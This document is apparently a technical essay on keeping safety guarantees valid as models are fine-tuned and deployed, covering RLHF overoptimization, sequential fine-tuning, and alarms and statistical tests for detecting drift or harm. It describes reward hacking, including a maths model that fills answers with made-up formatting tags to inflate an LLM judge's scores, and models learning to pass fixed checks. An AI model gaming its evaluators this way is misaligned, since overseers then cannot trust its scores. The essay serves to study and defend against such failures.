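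Çağatan and Akgün then tightened PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001 for this model. The divergence between successive policies still increased, and the model still overoptimized. They attribute the difference between the two sets of runs to the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back more strongly as it moves away from the reference policy. An entropy bonus doesn't pull the policy back, since it rewards the model more for responses as they become less likely.

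Models also differed in how much divergence they could tolerate. The middle-sized model overoptimized severely at KL divergences similar to those at which the smallest and largest models trained without collapsing. Each setting had only one run, so chance may explain part of this pattern. The experiments also cover only one task and fairly small models.

### Moving the reference policy

When developers reset the reference policy, they often do so to let the model move further from where it started. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that in long training runs the KL term can come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates, so it replaces the reference with a recent snapshot of the model and restarts the optimizer. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models to reason more briefly, refreshes the reference at fixed intervals to avoid "a single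 large drift", but many small drifts can still add up to a large one.

The reference model can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning, as Lambert notes, so a reported KL divergence means little unless the developer says which model it was measured from.

Some evidence suggests that resets do more than weaken the penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, resets raised the share of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's summaries that a gold reward model preferred to the reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. Late in each round, after the proxy reward had stopped rising, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own outputs, so the next round started from a policy whose outputs it scored more reliably.

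The benefit varied between models and tasks. Resets made almost no difference to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on summaries (82.0% with resets, 82.5% without). On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with resets, winning 49.2% of comparisons with them and 52.8% without. These figures measure the quality of answers, not whether the later reference policies were safe.

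### One fine-tune after another

Companies also change models in larger steps, by fine-tuning the same model for one purpose after another. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn. They scored each version on refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias, and averaged the three scores.

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
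|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

With ordinary LoRA, the second and third fine-tuning steps did more damage than the first. SafeAnchor keeps updates mostly out of the weight directions that matter for safety, and recalculates those directions after every step. Without the recalculation, the score after three steps was 80.1 instead of 85.2. Recalculating helps because the directions are valid only near the weights they were calculated from.

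Even so, SafeAnchor lost about two points per step. Someone comparing each version only with the previous one might mistake a two-point loss for noise, but five such losses add up to almost ten points.

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) found that the damage a fine-tuning step does to safety can depend on the steps before it. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on code, German summaries and science questions, in all six orders. Every sequence ended with more harmful compliance than it started with, though not every step increased it. In one Mistral sequence, harmful compliance fell from 72.9% to 57.9% at the last step, still above the original 52.1%.

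Training Llama on science questions as the first of three steps raised harmful compliance from 5.8% to 10.4%, an increase of 4.6 points. As the last step, the same training raised it by 12.9 points in one order and 21.7 in another. A developer who tested this fine-tune only on the original model would have badly underestimated its effect after the other steps. But in the *SafeAnchor* experiments, the order of training on medicine, law and code hardly mattered, and final scores for ordinary LoRA ranged from 40.5 to 44.9. Whether order matters probably depends on the tasks and on what the score includes.

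Anchoring every step to the original model worked well in these experiments. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained the models to match the original model's outputs on 500 stored examples, harmful compliance averaged 4.9% for Llama after three tasks. For Mistral it averaged 46.7%, because the original Mistral already complied with half of the harmful requests and anchoring preserved this fault.

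### What a renewed check buys

A direct test of each new model is valid at any distance from the original, so a model 50 nats away can be tested as well as the original was. Small steps are still useful between tests. Suppose a test shows that the harmful-answer rate is below 0.1%, and the next update moves the model by a total variation distance of at most 0.01. The new rate is then below 1.1% on the same kind of prompts, and another test can bring that bound back down.

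Fresh human preferences renew the reward in a similar way. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model in four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled new pairs of responses from the latest policy, and they trained a new proxy reward model on the labels. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the starting model. When each round restarted training from the original model, the gold reward stayed positive at such distances by the fourth round.

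The gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. The best method kept all the preferences from earlier rounds, so the compute needed to train each reward model grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Each round also required new labels.

Wolf and colleagues found steady improvement when every round restarted from the original model. When they used the same method of collecting preferences but continued from the latest policy, divergence from the original compounded, and the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. New data could correct the reward model, but continued training did not undo what the policy had already learned. Restarting, however, gives up whatever the policy could have gained by building on earlier rounds.

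Automated safety checks take much less time. After each fine-tune, SafeAnchor tests the model on 200 harmful requests, which takes about five minutes of an almost eight-hour pipeline. If the refusal rate is below 95% of the original model's, it trains the model briefly on safety examples. This happened after 3 of 15 fine-tunes. If each version instead had to keep only 95% of the previous version's refusal rate, 20 versions in a row could pass while the rate fell to 36% of its original value.

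A test of 200 requests is too small to establish that harm is rare. To show with 95% confidence that the harmful-answer rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs to test about 3,000 independent prompts and get no harmful answers. To have 95% confidence in the results of 20 updates together, the developer needs about 6,000 prompts per update, or 120,000 in total.

### When training adapts to the check

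Those prompts have to be new each time, because an unsafe model that passed the old ones by luck may pass them again, and any later version that behaves the same way on them may pass too.

A model can also learn to satisfy a fixed check. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a small model trained on maths using scores from another language model, which could see the correct answers. The judge's scores rose sharply, but true accuracy peaked early and then fell as the model filled its answers with brackets and made-up formatting tags, which the judge wrongly rewarded. A developer who used that judge to approve each new reference point would have approved worse and worse models. A larger model trained in this way fell from 37.5% accuracy to 1.9% without a penalty, but reached 55.5% with a KL penalty.

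A check can miss damage even when the model has not learned to fool it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also trained Mistral on example refusals while matching the original model's outputs. Harmful compliance on their main test fell from 52.1% to 7.4%, and scores on the three tasks held up. But the model refused 61.5% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 13.0%. Repeating the harmful-compliance and task tests after every step would not have revealed this increase.

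## How can we detect that a model has left the region?

Someone monitoring a deployed model needs two alarms. A distance alarm goes off when the model or its inputs have moved further from the reference point than a guarantee allows, so the guarantee no longer applies. A harm alarm goes off when the model's behaviour has become worse than a stated limit. All four combinations of distance and harm can occur:

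| | Behaviour acceptable | Behaviour harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | Light fine-tuning leaves refusals unchanged | Training removes the safety warnings from 5% of answers, which takes only 0.05 nats |
| Outside the region | Every answer now opens with a greeting that used to appear once in a million answers, which takes 13.8 nats | The proxy reward keeps rising over hundreds of nats while the answers get worse |

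A distance alarm would go off for the greeting but not for the lost warnings. A harm alarm wouldn't go off for the greeting, and it would catch the lost warnings only if its test checked for warnings. A harm alarm also usually needs some bad answers before it can go off, whereas a distance alarm can go off before any harm occurs.

What a developer can measure depends on the space in which the guarantee holds. Most of these quantities have come up already.

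| Space | Quantity to track | Access needed | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output distributions | KL divergence per response in both directions, and the largest KL at any token | Token probabilities from both models | Prompts and answers missing from the sample |
| Inputs | Difference between the test prompts and users' prompts | Users' prompts | A change in the right answer to the same prompt |
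| Weights | VISAGE or the Overlap Score | Both sets of weights | Harms other than complying with dangerous requests, and directions that became sensitive later |
| Activations | Probe scores, and the second-order check on gradient estimates | Internal activations | Features that did not vary in the probe's training data |

Evidence that activations reveal overoptimization is still limited. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compared one policy's hidden states on eight overoptimized responses and eight normal ones, and found clear differences. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model had learned to favour apologies. If overoptimized responses share wording like this, a text search might distinguish them from normal ones as well as hidden states do.

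### Testing whether anything has changed

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of measurements could have come from the same source. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) introduces a very cheap one for people who use a model over the internet and can't see its weights. The user sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because the provider processes other users' requests at the same time.

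The test collects ten replies on each of two occasions. For each token, it takes the absolute difference between the two average log-probabilities, then averages these differences across tokens. To check whether the result is unusually large, it shuffles the 20 replies into two random groups many times and recalculates. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the original.

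To measure the test's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. The test distinguished altered versions from originals with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for asking 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for comparing longer answers to 25 prompts. The uncertainty ranges of the first two scores overlap, so the test's clearer advantage is its cost, which would be $0.14 for a year of hourly checks, compared with $332 for the algebra questions. All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning. In the smallest model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as one step of full fine-tuning.

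They also monitored 189 live services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. No provider confirmed a change, so nobody knows how many of the 37 were real. The live version compared each set of 24 hourly replies with the 24 before it, so it could miss slow drift.

This method detects only that a model has moved, so new hardware or a fix for a jailbreak can trigger it. It also needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through one large gateway returned.

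### Reweighting old test results

When users' prompts differ from the test prompts, the old results may still be useful. Let p(x) be the probability of prompt x in the tests and q(x) its probability in deployment. The importance weight is

w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

Averaging the test results with these weights estimates the failure rate in deployment, provided the model behaves the same way on each prompt as it did in testing.

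Suppose a developer tested a chatbot on 900 English and 100 Zulu prompts, and half of its users now write in Zulu. To match this new mix, the developer weights each English test by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each Zulu test by 0.5/0.1, or 5. If 9 English and 10 Zulu tests failed, the failure rate rises from 1.9% to 5.5% after reweighting.

The reweighted estimate is noisier because it depends heavily on 100 Zulu prompts. The effective sample size measures this loss:

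n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size here is 1,000²/2,778, or 360, so the 1,000 tests are about as informative as 360 tests drawn from the new mix. In general, it is about n/(1 + χ²), where n is the number of tests and χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the deployment prompts from the test prompts.

The effective sample size can be large even when the tests don't cover all the new prompts. If the developer had tested only English, every test would have a weight of 0.5, and the formula would still give the full 1,000. The average weight is a better warning, because it should be close to 1 and here would be 0.5.

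Nobody knows p and q for real prompts, so a common approach is to train a classifier to tell test prompts from users' prompts, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a prompt an 80% probability of coming from users, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The classifier can be wrong, especially about kinds of prompt it has rarely seen.

Reweighting works much less well when the model itself has changed, because each old response gets the weight π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), which is a product of one factor per token. If the chi-squared divergence is 0.01 at every token, 1 + χ² for a 1,000-token response is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. A thousand old responses would be worth less than one new one, so the developer should generate new responses and test those.

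### From a measured distance to a risk

If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true failure rate is about 0.3%. A model that fails 0.3% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, since (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Now suppose no case is more than 20 times as likely in deployment as in the tests. The total probability of failure can then be at most 20 times as high, so the limit rises to 6%. To keep the limit in deployment at one in 10,000, the developer would need about 600,000 tests without a failure. Even without a shift, the developer would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 failure at least once.

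The factor of 20 has to hold for the cases that fail, and these may be too rare to measure. A classifier trained on a few thousand prompts can't tell whether a one-in-a-million prompt has become 20 or 2,000 times more likely. The 6% limit therefore depends on an assumption that the developer has to justify in some other way, such as by knowing who the new users are.

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, prove a more general limit that doesn't need a cap on every case. It uses the Hellinger distance H, where

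H² = 1 − Σ √(P(x)·Q(x)).

H is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no case in common. The proof treats the square roots of a distribution's probabilities as the coordinates of an arrow of length 1. The angle between the arrows for P and Q is arccos(1 − H²), and an error rate of e corresponds to an angle of arcsin √e. Moving from P to Q can add at most the first angle to the second. Their formula for the error rate is therefore equivalent to

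e_Q ≤ sin²(arcsin √e_P + arccos(1 − H²)),

as long as the two angles add up to no more than 90 degrees.

If the error rate in testing is 0.3% and the Hellinger distance is 0.1, the angles are 3.1 and 8.1 degrees, and the limit on the error rate is 3.8%. Converting the same distance to total variation would give a looser limit of 14.4%. Unlike KL divergences, these angles can be added up over several updates.

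A limit that covers every shift of a given size is often much too cautious for a particular shift. For the change from 10% to 50% Zulu, the Hellinger distance is 0.32, and the limit on the error rate is 32%. The reweighted estimate was lower, at 5.5%, because it used the test results for each language.

Weber and colleagues treat the model as a black box, so their method works for large networks. They calculated error limits at 99% confidence for image classifiers and for language models that classify reviews and sentence pairs. When they generated 100,000 random changes to the mix of categories in an image dataset and a review dataset, the measured errors stayed within the limits. A developer can use the certificate to find how much worse a shift of a given size could make the model, but the certificate doesn't measure the size of the shift. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating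 that size, the Hellinger distance, from real data remains largely an open problem.

### Monitoring continuously

An ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate, run every hour for a year, would produce about 438 false alarms even if nothing changed. Sequential tests avoid this by treating evidence as money won in a series of fair bets. If the data haven't changed, someone who starts with 1 unit and bets that they have can't expect to gain, and by Ville's inequality, the chance that their wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c. If a developer sets the alarm at 100, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however often they look at the results.

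A conformal test martingale is one way to place these bets. It scores how strange each observation is, for example by the size of the model's error, and ranks that score among scores from before deployment. The p-value is roughly the share of scores at least as high, so strange observations get low p-values. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

A simple bet on low p-values multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 when the p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row would raise the wealth from 1 to about 125, which would set off an alarm with a threshold of 100.

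These tests also react to harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If its patients become younger, the test can raise an alarm even though sepsis is easier to predict in younger patients. The paper's weighted version of the test multiplies each old score's contribution to the p-value by an importance weight, so that a shift the weights account for no longer counts as evidence for an alarm.

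A second martingale is computed from the inputs alone. If it rises while the weighted one stays low, the inputs have shifted but reweighting has corrected for the shift. If both rise, the shift is too large for reweighting to correct. If only the weighted one rises, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed, as it might with a new strain of bacteria.

On a dataset of medical spending, a shift that had not made the predictions less reliable set off the standard test but not the weighted test. For harmful changes on three datasets, the weighted test took an average of 116 to 190 observations to raise an alarm, while a method that tracks errors directly took 537 to 803. These experiments used tabular data and small images, so they don't show how well the weighted test works on language models.

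Early versions of the paper left out an assumption that the theorem needed, and Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with only three observations. The corrected theorem allows a new observation to depend on earlier ones, but not on their order. Successive turns of a conversation would usually break this condition, so someone applying the method to a chatbot should treat each whole conversation as one observation.

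### Sequential tests on language models

Richter, He and colleagues (2024) applied betting to pairs of answers in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. An original model and a possibly altered one answer the same prompt, and a separate program scores both answers for toxicity. A small neural network, trained on earlier pairs, bets on how the two sets of scores differ.

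Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral chatbots and saved ten altered versions of each. They then tried to detect the changes with a test that compares two sets of answers. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of the altered Llama versions, even among those closest to the original. When both sets of answers came from the same model, it raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

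The user can also set a tolerance ε, which divides the wealth by e^ε after every prompt. Richter and colleagues set it to 0.0038, the difference they measured when Llama 3 generated text with different sampling settings. Over 1,000 prompts this divides the wealth by about 45, so only a difference larger than ε can build up enough evidence. Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks increased toxicity, and one such model was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

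In a test of translation quality, the alarm went off after about 100 prompts because the new model was much better. The method is therefore a distance alarm, although it measures distance in a behaviour people care about. Richter and colleagues say it isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which appear only after a particular trigger.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm that goes off when a lower limit on the average failure rate since deployment exceeds an upper limit on the original rate plus a tolerance. People have to label some answers as right or wrong, which is expensive, so another model labels many more. The method uses the human labels to correct that model's bias. For example, if the labelling model finds 8% errors overall, but finds 7% on a sample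 where people find 11%, the method adds the 4-point difference and estimates 12%.

One test of the alarm used a model with 2 billion parameters that answered exam-style questions. Each step had one human-labelled question and 15 unlabelled ones. Harder questions were added from step 200, and the true average failure rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm went off at around step 500, compared with 530 with only the human labels. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model and a tuned version of the method, it went off at step 450 on average.

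Even the best of these alarms came about 170 steps late, and the default setting allowed a total false alarm probability of 25%. A stricter setting would delay the alarm further. Averaging failures over the whole deployment also adds delay. If a model fails 1% of the time for 10,000 steps and then 5% of the time, its average failure rate takes another 3,333 steps to reach 2%. Restarting the average after each update would shorten this delay. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) also uses betting to monitor failure rates while controlling the false alarm rate.

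### Disagreement among reward models

During training, a developer can score each response with several reward models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses models trained on different parts of the data or from different random starting points, and measures their disagreement by the standard deviation of their scores. High disagreement suggests that a response is unlike the training data, and overoptimization tends to begin with such responses.

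Disagreement can also lower the reward directly. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common rules are special or limiting cases of

r̃ = −β·log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E averages over the reward models. A very large β gives their mean score and a very small β the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

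Suppose eight models score a response 1 and two score it −1, so the mean is 0.6. With β = 0.1, the formula gives −0.84, close to the lowest score, but the version for normal distributions gives about −3, lower than any model's score. A developer who uses that version assumes that the disagreement is roughly bell-shaped, which it isn't when a minority of models has noticed a flaw. Hahami and colleagues offer theory without experiments, and they note that the disagreement must be calibrated, meaning that it tracks how wrong the scores are.

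Reward models can also all make the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the models share. If every model overrates long answers by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were one point better.

When the errors of J models have an average correlation of ρ, the models are worth only

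J / (1 + (J − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. In their tests, four models were worth about 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 1.8. With best-of-n sampling, the limit on how much the winning average score overstates quality grows with √(log n). Four such models reduce this limit by only 18% compared with one model, whereas four independent models would halve it.

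In a test on maths problems, averaging five reward models helped a little. It raised the share of chosen answers that were correct by 2.8 percentage points over a single model, and the scores overstated quality less. Afrin and Shihab also derive a certificate that compares the scores with two outside measures of quality, but with 80 pairs of answers it ruled nothing out. They estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

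Evaluating the answers directly gives a better alarm, when developers can do it. *EvalStop* (2026) reports that an alarm based on evaluation scores was right 98.3% of the times it went off, and stopped only 1.5% of healthy training runs. An alarm triggered when the training loss levelled off caught 38.3% of the runs that were exploiting their reward, and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones. The loss levels off at a similar point in both kinds of run, so it doesn't distinguish them well.

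### Who checks the detector?

The main objection to all these methods is that detectors, like the models they monitor, depend on familiar data. Developers use known examples to train probes, reward models and toxicity scorers and to set their thresholds. A large shift could therefore make the detector and the model fail together. A betting test limits false alarms about changes in the scores, but it can't show whether the scores still measure what they did before the shift.

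One option is to combine detectors that fail for different reasons. If three detectors each miss 20% of failures independently, all three will miss the same failure only 0.8% of the time. But if they all miss 15% of failures for a common reason, adding more detectors of the same kind can't bring the combined miss rate below 15%. A probe, a human reviewer and a program that checks answers are more likely to make different mistakes than three language models are. Different sources can also measure different things. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside reward models from different families and found that the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

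Developers can also plant failures to see whether the detector finds them, as Chauvin and colleagues did with altered weights and Richter and colleagues did with removed safety training. If a detector catches all of 59 randomly chosen planted failures, its detection rate for failures of that kind is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. That result is little evidence about kinds of failure that nobody planted. It would help to include some failures made by people who don't know how the detector works, and others by people who know and try to evade it.

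The most direct check is to evaluate the model again after each update, with people judging at least some of the answers. We then measure the model's behavior instead of relying on an assumption about the detector, just as new preference labels provided a measurement for the reward model in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues. This is also the most expensive option, so cheaper detectors are most useful for deciding when to run one of these evaluations.

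### What an alarm should trigger

When a distance alarm goes off, the developer should re-evaluate the model. The developer might run the one-token check every hour, follow an alarm with a few hundred prompts on the behaviours that matter most, and repeat the full safety tests if those prompts show a difference. The developer should stop citing the old guarantee until the results are in.

A harm alarm calls for faster action. If the failures began after an update, the developer can go back to the last version that passed and investigate afterwards. Going back may not help if the users have changed rather than the model, because the earlier version may fail on the new prompts too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the developer may then have to stop the deployment and retrain the model.

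Sometimes a narrower claim is enough. Suppose a chatbot passed 1,000 English tests without a failure, and its users then started writing in Zulu. The developer can still claim a failure rate below 0.3% for English prompts like those in the tests, but should make no claim about Zulu. If a failure could be serious, the developer should switch off Zulu answers until the model has passed as many tests in Zulu.
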